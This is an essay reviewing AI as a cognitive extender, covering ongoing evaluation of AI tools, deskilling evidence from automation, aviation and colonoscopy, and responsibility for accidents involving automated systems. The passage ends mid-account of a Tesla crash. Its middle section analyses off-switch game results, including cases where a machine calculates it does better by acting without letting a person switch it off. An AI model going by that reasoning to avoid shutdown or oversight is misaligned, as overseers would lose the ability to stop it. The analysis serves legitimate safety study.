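1. A resource belongs to a coupled system only if it is reliable, accessible and trustworthy.
2. An AI that meets these conditions at first may later stop meeting them.
3. If people evaluated the AI only at the start, its later reliability wouldn't matter, which makes no sense.
4. So the evaluation must continue for as long as the coupling does, and the human part must carry it out.

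The third step is doubtful. If the ink in Otto's notebook fades until he can't read it, the notebook stops meeting the conditions, whether or not he has noticed. The argument therefore shows that the AI must keep meeting the conditions, but not that the person must keep checking.

This gap leads to the objection that maintainability is a rule of prudence, not a mark of the mental. A sensible driver has her brakes inspected, but uninspected brakes are still part of the car. The best reply is that a person must be able to withdraw their trust. If Otto were unable to doubt his notebook, whatever was written in it, we might say that it had power over him rather than that it served as his memory. On this view, part of endorsing a resource is being able to re-evaluate it.

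But people have prejudices and delusions they can't get rid of, and nobody doubts that these are in their minds. So the objection succeeds, though it hardly affects Oliveira's practical purpose, since a person deciding how to live with an AI needs good rules more than a definition of the mind.

The condition also seems to break parity, because it requires Otto to audit his notebook and chatbot users to audit their chatbots, although Inga doesn't keep auditing her memory. One answer is that Inga does check her memory in a modest way. Some memories feel doubtful to her, and she will correct her belief if she finds an office block where she expected the museum. Her memory also has no supplier that can replace it overnight. Parity requires the same treatment for things that play the same role, and an AI that a company can change without telling the user doesn't play quite the same role as Inga's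 memory.

This defends re-evaluation but not removal. Inga's memory remains hers even though she can't remove it, however bad it becomes. Clark compares the parity principle to a veil of ignorance, under which we judge what a part does without knowing whether it is inside the head, to avoid a prejudice in favour of biology. Oliveira cites the comparison, but his condition gives the biological part the last word, so applying it requires knowing which part is biological. Butler similarly counted only whatever has the final say as the mind, and Clark's reply to him applies here too.

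Another objection is that constant evaluation conflicts with automatic endorsement. Oliveira writes that the human mind decides whether to keep the system in place "each moment the system is required to act". Someone who did this literally would never accept anything automatically, so no AI could meet all four conditions at once.

She can avoid the conflict by trusting individual answers and testing the AI as a whole from time to time. Suppose she checks 50 randomly chosen answers a month against a trustworthy source and investigates if she finds four or more errors. If the AI's error rate is 2%, she will have a false alarm about once every 56 months. If an update has raised the rate to 10%, she has about a 75% chance of discovering it in the first month and about 94% within two. Between checks, she can accept answers as readily as Otto does. This approach requires evaluation only at intervals,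 which is a weaker condition than the evaluation at every moment that Oliveira requires.

A harder objection to answer is that the person evaluates the AI with judgment the AI has already shaped. A user who has adopted the AI's standards of good writing will find that its writing meets her standards. One of Oliveira's reviewers asked a related question, which was what would happen if the AI did the maintaining. Oliveira replies that the AI must be subordinate to the person and have a switch-off mechanism. The switch would let the user stop the AI, but it wouldn't help her recognize when she should.

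A better reply is to base the evaluation on something the AI hasn't influenced. Before starting, the user could write down what would make her stop and give the list to a friend who doesn't use the system. She could also keep a set of questions with known answers, or take a week away from the AI before deciding whether to continue. Nobody's judgment is free of all influence, but the evaluation only needs to be free of the AI's influence.

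She still has to take the result seriously, which Cheng failed to do after asking for outside criticism and then having the AI answer it. Wiener expected only limited success from such self-examination, even in science. He wrote that a scientist's belief that science serves human ends needs "a continual scanning and re-evaluation which is only partly possible".

Maintainability is then reduced to a rule for using AI safely. The person should be able to stop using the AI, and should periodically test it with methods the AI hasn't influenced.

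### Whether a clever machine can also be obedient

A switch-off mechanism is of little use if the machine can disable it, and Wiener thought a machine couldn't be both completely intelligent and completely subservient. He doesn't spell out why, but his argument may be that sooner or later the owner will give an order that would defeat her own purpose, and the machine will be clever enough to see this. If it obeys, she loses the benefit of its intelligence, and if it does something else, it isn't subservient. The cleverer the machine is, the more often it will face this choice.

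Wiener thought the conflict had already begun on a small scale. By 1960, checkers programs could learn to beat their programmers in 10 to 20 hours of training and play. In his view, the programs had escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a machine whose intelligence gives it a reason to let a person stop it. The machine's goal is whatever is best for her, but it isn't sure what that is. It is considering some action and has three options:

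- It can act at once, without giving her a chance to stop it.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell her what it plans and wait, and she then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the machine thinks that the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. If it acts at once, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

If it waits, and she always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and switches the machine off when it is bad:

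0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is better by 4, the expected harm she prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine of this kind never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and strictly gains whenever it is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad for her. Her decision gives it free information about what she wants, and free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

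Real people make mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − ε) + 0.2 × (−20) × ε = 8 − 12ε

Waiting is worth more than 4 only while ε is below one third. If she decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth only 2, and the machine does better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

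The kind of mistake also matters, as it did for the reviewer who missed some errors and changed some right answers to wrong ones. If the person sometimes allows a bad action but never blocks a good one, waiting is worth 8 − 4ε, which is never less than the value of acting at once. If she sometimes blocks a good action but never allows a bad one, waiting is worth 8 − 8ε and has no advantage once she blocks half of the good actions. In this example, an overcautious person weakens the machine's reason to defer more than a careless one does.

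So the game is only a partial answer to Wiener. The machine is intelligent and it defers, but it does so because it has calculated that deferring is worthwhile, and it has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident. If it learns enough to put the chance of a bad outcome at only 2%, acting at once is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.2ε. Waiting is then better only if she is wrong less than about 4% of the time. Wiener was talking about complete intelligence and complete subservience, and the game gives no reason to think that a machine could have both.

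The result also depends on several assumptions. The machine must already aim at what is good for the person, which is a large part of what its designers are trying to achieve. It must estimate its own uncertainty and the person's error rate sensibly. The person must know how much the action is worth to her. Finally, the machine must lose nothing by waiting for her answer, which isn't the case when it has to brake within half a second.

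Two later papers relax some of these assumptions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled human error and the machine's beliefs with particular mathematical curves. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these curves typically unrealistic and works out what the machine will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. It finds that the machine's choice depends on five statistics. The machine can therefore defer to the human without those particular curves, but it isn't guaranteed to, and a designer would have to know something about the five statistics to predict whether it will.

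*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. It finds that even a machine helping a perfectly rational person may do best to avoid giving that person a chance to switch it off. For example, suppose the machine can see that an action is worth +10, but the person knows only that half of such actions are worth −20. Given what she knows, she would be right to switch the machine off. Unless the machine can convince her, it serves her better by going ahead without asking. This is close to Wiener's original worry, because a machine that works much faster than people will often know things they don't.

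The game also treats the person's error rate as fixed, but in a coupled system the AI can change it. Suppose she has worked with the AI for so long that she approves whatever it proposes. Waiting for her approval is then worth 4, the same as acting without her, because she allows the bad actions as well as the good ones. The AI would still ask her every time and she could still refuse, but she would be no safer than if it never asked.

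## Losing the skill to take a task back

Oliveira's maintainability condition requires that a person be able to remove the AI from her thinking. But after she switches it off, she may no longer know how to do the work herself.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained how people who run automated factories, power stations and aircraft lose the skill to take over. Designers automate a job partly because they think people do it badly, and they leave people the parts that nobody knows how to automate, including taking over when something goes wrong. But the automation has removed the routine work that operators used to practise on.

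Experienced operators move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while beginners overcorrect and make the output swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so experienced operators who have spent years watching a machine run the plant may handle it like beginners. They also take over only when something is wrong with the plant, which is when the job needs more skill than usual. If the output then swings, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged their own actions.

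Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because people so rarely have to step in. The same applies to someone who reviews an AI's answers. If the AI's error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, she sees an error about once in 500 answers instead of once in 50, and gets a tenth of the practice at recognizing errors.

### Lost skills, missing skills and lost awareness

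Suppose three operators at the same plant would all fail to take over from the automation. The first ran the plant by hand for years, but not in the past decade. The second joined after the plant was automated and has never run it by hand. The third ran it by hand yesterday, but hasn't been paying attention for the past hour.

Experienced operators need practice to keep their manual skills. Bainbridge suggests letting them control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practice on a simulator if that isn't possible. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual.

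Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Newcomers need a period of doing the job without the automation. Refresher practice won't help them because they have no skills to refresh, and lectures won't do much because people learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing what happens. Their training also has to teach general ways of solving problems, since they can't rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen.

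The distracted operator has the skill he needs, but he doesn't know what state the plant is in. Bainbridge notes that people about to take over a manual plant may arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it is doing. The operator couldn't have stayed aware of the plant's state by watching the screens, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. He needs alarms, and automation that fails obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide the fault until it is beyond control.

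The operator also needs time to work out what is wrong. If stopping the plant causes little loss, it can shut itself down while he does this. An aircraft can't shut down in flight, so its crew needs well-rehearsed responses that keep it stable while they think.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, concluded in its 2012 final report that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

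The two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night, in thin air where an aeroplane responds more sharply to the controls. The captain had left to rest about eight minutes earlier. The icing disturbed the speed readings for only about a minute, and the crew could have got through that minute by holding a suitable pitch and thrust. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aeroplane climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

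A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it, and the crew never identified the stall. The BEA thought they might have mistaken the signs of the stall for signs of flying too fast, and the pilot at the controls said he had the impression of a very high speed. The warning also became misleading. It stopped when the measured speed dropped so low that the computers rejected the data, and it started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do.

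Losing awareness of the situation contributed heavily to the accident. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, and had under three minutes to understand the state of an aeroplane that was already falling. The operators Bainbridge described allowed themselves at least five times as long to do this for a plant that was working normally.

According to the BEA, the co-pilots also had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable speed readings there. The accident is therefore weaker evidence that pilots forget how to fly than people often think, because these pilots had never learned the skill they most needed. To address both problems, the BEA called for regular exercises in manual flying and stall recovery, including at high altitude, and asked regulators to consider requiring an instrument that shows pilots the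 angle at which the wings meet the air.

### The Polish endoscopists

The best-known evidence that AI can erode a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was used. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the introduction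 to give doctors time to get used to the system.

The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, though these are rare enough that the study could easily have missed a difference.

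In the later months, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI. This was a higher rate than they achieved without AI in the same months, but no higher than their rate before AI was introduced. One explanation is that exposure to AI had weakened the doctors' own skills, and using AI made up for only about half of the loss. If so, as Budzyń and colleagues point out, some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, because the skills of the doctors working without it had already declined.

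Another explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The drop remained after adjusting for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. Busier doctors may also have hurried, but the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

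Even if the AI caused the drop, three months seems a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The researchers suggest that people who rely on such systems become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without them. If that explains the drop, the doctors still had the skill but weren't fully using it. They would need a way to stay alert on days without AI more than they would need retraining.

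Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after they used AI. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

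With statistical adjustment, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI than before it. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth afterwards were 0.93 times what they had been before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69, so a drop that large is unlikely in the Norwegian group, though the Polish estimate is itself uncertain. The results for inexperienced doctors are less reliable, because three of the seven performed 25 examinations or fewer in the last period.

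The Norwegian comparison was planned in advance, but it wasn't randomised either, and it used a slightly different measure. The Norwegian doctors also knew in the last period that the AI was gone, whereas the Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without it. Perhaps doctors relax more when they expect to have the AI back the next day.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes another study, by Okumura and colleagues, of more than 4,700 colonoscopies at one centre over three years. Detection without AI did not decline. It improved among doctors who had initially found adenomas in at least 25% of patients, but not among the others. The team included developers of the AI, so an independent repeat would be welcome. Together, these studies make a general loss of skill among experienced endoscopists look less likely than the Polish result alone suggested.

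### Learning with an AI's help

Someone who learns a job with AI may never acquire the skill to do it without AI. In the only colonoscopy study of this kind, however, doctors who had trained with AI did better without it than doctors who had not. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors from each group over each doctor's first 1,000 examinations without AI. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The researchers suspect that frequent alerts during training had taught the first group to look more carefully. But with three doctors in each group, one gifted trainee could account for much of the difference.

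In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues report a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. The students practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a tutoring version, or with only their books and notes. The tutoring version gave hints prepared with teachers' help and was set up not to give away answers. Compared with students who used only books and notes, those with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice and those with the tutor scored 127% higher. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had practised without AI, despite their much higher practice scores.

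Programmers show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant weren't significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. People who asked the AI to explain things tended to score better than people who had it write the code. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the keener learners may simply have asked for more explanations.

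AI can also help students learn. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025), Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a class, and in less time. They took the test soon after the lesson, so the results don't show how much they remembered a month later.

The quality of finished work doesn't reliably show how much its author has learned. Yan, Fang and Zou (2026), in *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking*, describe a randomised study in which students who used ChatGPT wrote essays about as good as those of students helped by a human expert, but did much less to monitor and direct their own thinking. In Yan and colleagues' own survey of 421 Chinese undergraduates, heavier users of AI rated their analytical skills more highly. This is weak evidence that their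 skills were better, because people may overrate a skill they seldom use alone.

These experiments suggest that AI prevents learning mainly when it does the step the learner needed to practise. An AI tutor that withholds the answer leaves that step to the learner. The experiments provide little evidence about whether people who already have a skill will lose it.

### When a lost skill is a harm

The taxi driver described by Telakivi and colleagues would have almost no navigation skill without her app. She developed her skill through the app, so she may never have learned to find her way by street signs. She isn't obviously worse off. She earns her living, and may drive more safely because the app warns her of speed limits. If the app fails one evening, she can borrow a phone, ask the passenger for directions or go home, and she loses some fares. If an ambulance driver had the same gap in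 her knowledge, a patient could die when the app failed.

People have rightly given up many skills to tools. Few drivers can navigate by the stars, and few accountants can do long division quickly on paper. Telakivi and colleagues accept that some of the capacities people have lost may be unnecessary for their well-being. But calculators are a reassuring example largely because they hardly ever fail, a failure costs a minute, and there is another one in the next room. A skill is worth keeping as a backup when three things are true together:

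- The tool can fail.
- The failure would be costly.
- Nobody else, and no other tool, can step in before the harm is done.

The taxi driver's app can fail, but her case doesn't meet the other two conditions. The case of the flight 447 pilots met all three. Whether an endoscopist's case does depends on how her AI fails. If it won't start, the clinic can often postpone the examination. If it misses a growth, the doctor watching the screen is probably the only person who could notice in time, and she needs the skill just to know that the AI has failed.

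A clinic that switches off the AI to keep its doctors in practice may miss some patients' growths. In the later months of the Polish study, doctors without AI found adenomas in about three fewer patients per hundred than doctors with it. Recorded examinations, shown without the AI's markings, would let doctors practise without putting patients at risk. Bainbridge similarly recommended simulators where operators could not practise on the real plant.

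The three conditions don't cover every skill worth having. Telakivi and colleagues imagine Sari, who buys a "moral enhancer" to make morally demanding decisions for her. She keeps doing the right thing but gradually loses her motivation to do it. Her loss seems real even if the device never fails. Pianists keep playing even though good recordings exist, and a person may likewise want to make her own moral decisions as part of how she wants to live.

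### Giving up a tool that everyone expects

Telakivi and colleagues write that giving up an AI extender can be hard because going back to an old habit takes willpower, the person's own ability may have weakened, and society may have come to rely on the tool. Their character Reko uses an assistant that plans his days and suggests his replies, until he feels he no longer makes his own choices. He can delete the app, but he would then have to plan his own days again, out of practice and with the same busy schedule that made him want help.

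Other people's expectations can make this much harder. The taxi driver could leave the app off on quiet Sundays and slowly learn the streets. But if her firm starts to set fares and promise arrival times based on the app's routes, she will look slow whenever she practises. The firm then hires drivers who don't know the city, because the app makes that knowledge unnecessary, and the older drivers who could have taught them retire. Each decision is sensible on its own, but when the app goes down or its supplier withdraws it, every driver is lost at once and nobody can step in. The skill is now worth keeping for the firm as a whole, even though it wasn't for her alone.

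Similarly, a software company that sets its targets expecting programmers to use AI will miss those targets if they work without it for a week. A hospital that has filled its appointment lists expecting AI to save time has no spare hours for doctors to practise working without it. Once all its doctors have worked with AI, the hospital may also be unable to measure how much skill they have lost, because it has no doctors who haven't used AI to compare them with.

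Schools and universities face the problem earlier, since they decide which skills people acquire. Hernández-Orallo and Vold expect that removing AI extenders for exams will become harder, and perhaps even unethical, as people rely on them more closely. But an exam taken with the AI doesn't show what the student could do if the AI failed. A nursing school could reasonably let students use AI for an essay and still test whether they can recognize a dangerous dose without it.

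Hernández-Orallo and Vold also recommend that designers make sure an extender can be removed without disabling the user, and that certification focus on what happens when an extender changes or stops working. A workplace can test how well it manages without a tool before it depends on the tool completely. The taxi firm could turn off the app for one quiet morning a month, pay its drivers for the lost time, and count how many passengers arrive late. If the number keeps rising, the firm still has time to ask the older drivers to teach the others.

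## Who is responsible for what the coupled system does

Suppose a navigation app sends a taxi driver the wrong way, she doesn't know the streets well enough to notice, and her passenger misses his flight. He could blame the driver, her firm, which stopped requiring drivers to know the city, or the company that makes the app, and each of them could blame the others.

Philosophers usually say that a person is to blame for a harm only if she knew what she was doing, or should have known (the knowledge condition), and could have acted differently (the control condition). A host who serves peanuts isn't to blame for a guest's allergic reaction if he had no way of knowing about the allergy, and a driver isn't to blame if her well-maintained brakes suddenly fail. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no one meets both conditions.

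### The lift that stranded an executive

In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn make such gaps inevitable. He begins with ordinary products, whose instructions pass control from the maker to the user. Everyone knows how a candle behaves, so someone who burns down his house with one has himself to blame. If the candle explodes, the blame goes to the manufacturer. The argument that learning machines are different runs roughly as follows:

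1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough knowledge of its behaviour and control over it.
2. The maker of a learning machine can't predict exactly what it will do, because she can't read what a neural network has learned and the machine may go on learning after she has sold it.
3. The operator often can't supervise it either, because it has more information than she does or works too fast.
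4. So nobody has enough control over some of the machine's actions to be responsible for them.
5. Most people would not accept doing without such machines, so society has to deal with the gap.

Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lift is not faulty, because learning by trial and error requires making some errors. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, then injures a child while running around the flat.

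The premise about makers is the weakest. The maker of the lift can't predict which executive it will strand, but she can estimate how often it will strand somebody. If one trip in 10,000 strands a passenger and the building has 5,000 trips a day, somebody will be stranded about every other day. Matthias replies that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't settle who is responsible. But people are often responsible for risks they know only as statistics. The owner of a dog that bites can't predict whom it will bite next, but we still blame her for letting it loose in a playground.

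Matthias's example of a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsies is weaker still. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but more likely to tell healthy people that they had one. They chose this trade-off deliberately, so they can be asked to defend it. Matthias grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning. He calls this a different point, but it is arguably the main one.

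### Who could answer for the machine

One reply to Matthias is that whoever chooses to delegate a decision is responsible for what follows. A machine has no right of its own to act, so it acts only on the authority of the person who set it to work. If a clinic manager lets an AI send job offers, she can't excuse an absurd offer by saying she didn't write it. This reply works well when the manager had a choice and could see the risk. If she tested the AI carefully and it failed in a way nobody had seen before, she is responsible only for taking a reasonable risk, and she doesn't deserve blame for that.

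Another reply is to trace the harm back to designers and managers, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition does. People decided what the machine would learn from, how long to test it and when to sell it, but there may have been 40 of them, each of whom made a small and defensible decision. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands in 1996. A company can reduce the problem by making one manager approve the product as a whole, as long as she has the power to refuse.

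The law can also make a company pay when nobody is to blame. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product owes compensation even if it took reasonable care, so the injured child's parents could recover the hospital costs. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is.

But they may want more than money. Someone should explain why the dog galloped and make sure it doesn't happen again, which an insurer can't do. Santoni de Sio (2021) proposes designing whole systems of people and machines that respond to the relevant human reasons. The paper rejects both the view that the responsibility gap is a false problem and the hope that new legal or technical tools will simply solve it.

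A true responsibility gap therefore requires a harm that nobody foresaw or should have foreseen, from a machine that people had good reason to use. Such harms happen, but they are probably rarer than Matthias suggests. More often, several people are partly responsible and each has a reason to blame another.

### Devices that give or take away moral capacities

Unlike the robot dog, which acts apart from its owners, an AI extender works within its user's thinking, so it may affect whether anyone can hold her responsible at all. Telakivi and colleagues distinguish excuses from exemptions. An excuse, such as a mistake or coercion, covers a particular action. An exemption, such as extreme immaturity or a serious mental disorder, means the person lacks the capacities that responsibility requires.

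They count someone as a moral agent only if she can choose freely, can work out what she ought to do in light of moral reasons, and has the motivation and ability to act on her conclusions. They then imagine six people whose devices each affect one of these capacities. The devices are hypothetical, though the technology for many of them exists.

| Person | Capacity | Without the device | With the device |
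|---|---|---|---|
| Mari | Free choice | A severe personality disorder leaves her unable to control her impulses | A smart shirt strengthens her impulse control |
| Riku | Deliberation | He can't read emotions, so he often doesn't notice that he has upset someone | A smart helmet reads faces, movements and tone of voice for him |
| Lisa | Motivation | She knows what she should do, but depression stops her from doing it | A pump gives her mood-lifting chemicals when she needs to act |
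| Reko | Free choice | He makes his own decisions | An assistant plans and prompts until his choices come from it |
| Jari | Deliberation | He remembers his past normally | A memory enhancer sometimes shows him events that never happened |
| Sari | Motivation | She does the right thing, but the effort tires her | A moral enhancer decides for her, and she stops caring about its advice |

On this view, the devices make Mari, Riku and Lisa moral agents in areas of life where they weren't before, and stop Reko, Jari and Sari from being moral agents in areas where they were. Becoming a moral agent also exposes a person to blame. Once Riku is used to his helmet, he can't as easily say that he didn't know a colleague was upset. If he leaves it at home because it flattens his hair, he is partly to blame for what he misses.

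The classification seems too strong for Riku and Jari. Riku wants to respect other people's feelings and can reason about the ones he knows of. He lacks information, and ignorance normally excuses particular actions without exempting the person from responsibility. Jari can still reason, but he starts from false memories. If he refuses to help a friend because he remembers a betrayal that never happened, he has an excuse until he has reason to suspect the device. Once he has found that two or three of these memories are false, he should check the next one before acting on it. The classification fits Mari better, because no information would give her control of her impulses.

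### Part of the agent when it helps

Telakivi and colleagues notice an asymmetry in how we judge Riku and Jari, who both rely on a device that affects how they deliberate. We readily say that Riku and his helmet together make up a moral agent. In Jari's case, we say that he alone is the moral agent and that his memory enhancer is interfering with him.

Their defence is that being part of a thinking system is different from being part of a moral agent. Both devices may equally be part of a thinking system, but a moral agent is something with the three capacities, so whatever gives it those capacities is part of it. Riku's helmet helps create a moral agent and is therefore part of one. Jari was already a moral agent, and his device only interferes.

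People sometimes make a similar distinction between a person and part of his own brain, so the asymmetry isn't just a prejudice against machines. If a brain tumour makes a man violent, he may say after the operation that the tumour did it, and his friends may agree. They still give him credit for his patience, though that also depends on his brain.

The defence has a problem when one device both helps and harms. Jari's enhancer often gives him true memories, so it would seem to be part of him when it reminds him of a promise but outside him when it gives him a false memory of a quarrel. Ordinary memory is sometimes wrong too, and nobody says that a man's memory stops being his when it is. On Clark and Chalmers's view, the wrong address in Twin Otto's notebook is his own false belief. Telakivi and colleagues could instead judge each device by its overall effect, but then a mostly accurate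 enhancer would be part of Jari, and so would its false memories.

Their defence shows that an agent and a thinking system can have different boundaries, but it doesn't explain very well why Jari has an excuse. A simpler explanation is that he couldn't have known the memory was false. For any action, we can ask whether the person, with the device on, had the knowledge and control that blame requires, without deciding whether the device is part of her. The answers mostly match theirs, except in the case of Sari, who still knows what is right and could presumably do it. Losing interest in doing the right thing isn't usually an excuse, though she has a better excuse if nobody warned her about this effect.

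### Praise for Ilari

Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD, has anxiety attacks that make his head feel "full of ants", and he bullies his teammates to relieve them. He usually tries to resist, and sometimes succeeds with enormous effort. His coach praises him when he succeeds and blames the condition when he doesn't. Then Ilari gets a smartwatch that detects an approaching attack, buzzes, and reminds him how to calm down. (Researchers designed a similar wristband for children in 2010.) He now behaves much better with much less effort, and Telakivi and colleagues ask whether he deserves more credit or less.

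The coach was praising Ilari for doing something very hard. It is reasonable to praise him less as it gets easier, since nobody congratulates the other athletes for not bullying anyone. But Ilari has no reason to want that praise back, because his teammates can rely on him, which is worth more to him than occasional praise. Telakivi and colleagues make the related point that, without the device, he must do more to fulfil ordinary duties than morality normally requires of anyone.

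He also still has to calm himself, because the watch only warns him. If it injected a sedative instead, he would deserve credit for wearing it but hardly any for each peaceful training session. Since he can now control himself, his coach may fairly blame him if he takes the watch off because he wants to fight.

### The nearest human

After an accident in a complicated system, people tend to look first at whoever was at the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The human operator protects the technology instead, by taking the blame for a system she barely controlled.

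At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off pumps that would have helped. News reports blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that the designers had given them poor information and managers had ignored filters that kept clogging.

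She describes the pilots of Air France 447 in the same way. Under the certification standards she cites, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failed handover can only count as the pilot's failure.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to its technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish thinks the technicians avoided blame partly because they had no way of knowing about the fault and because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry.

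She writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. But official records can help test both parts of the idea, that the operator took most of the blame and had little control.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, describes a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A test car running Uber's self-driving software hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

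| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The software detected the woman, but it never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path |
| About 1 second | The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, looked up |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph and killed her. Uber's design did not let the software brake in an emergency and relied on the operator instead. Elish adds that Uber's software disabled Volvo's built-in safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time.

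The NTSB found that the operator was distracted by her phone throughout the trip and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of safeguards against complacency as contributing causes. It also mentioned that the pedestrian was impaired and crossing away from a crosswalk, and that Arizona's oversight of testing was weak. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

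The operator took the criminal blame, as the idea of a crumple zone would predict, but it is harder to argue that she had little control. The car approached at 45 mph, a speed at which it would cover about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds, so an attentive operator would probably have had time to brake after seeing the pedestrian. The car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes, so the half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge described doesn't excuse her. But Uber controlled what would happen if she stopped watching, and it had provided nothing else to stop the car.

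### The verdict against Tesla

A jury in Florida divided the blame for another crash between a driver and a company. The facts come from the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. Autopilot limited the speed to 45 mph on that road, but he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

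The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning of them and didn't brake. It hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was seriously injured.

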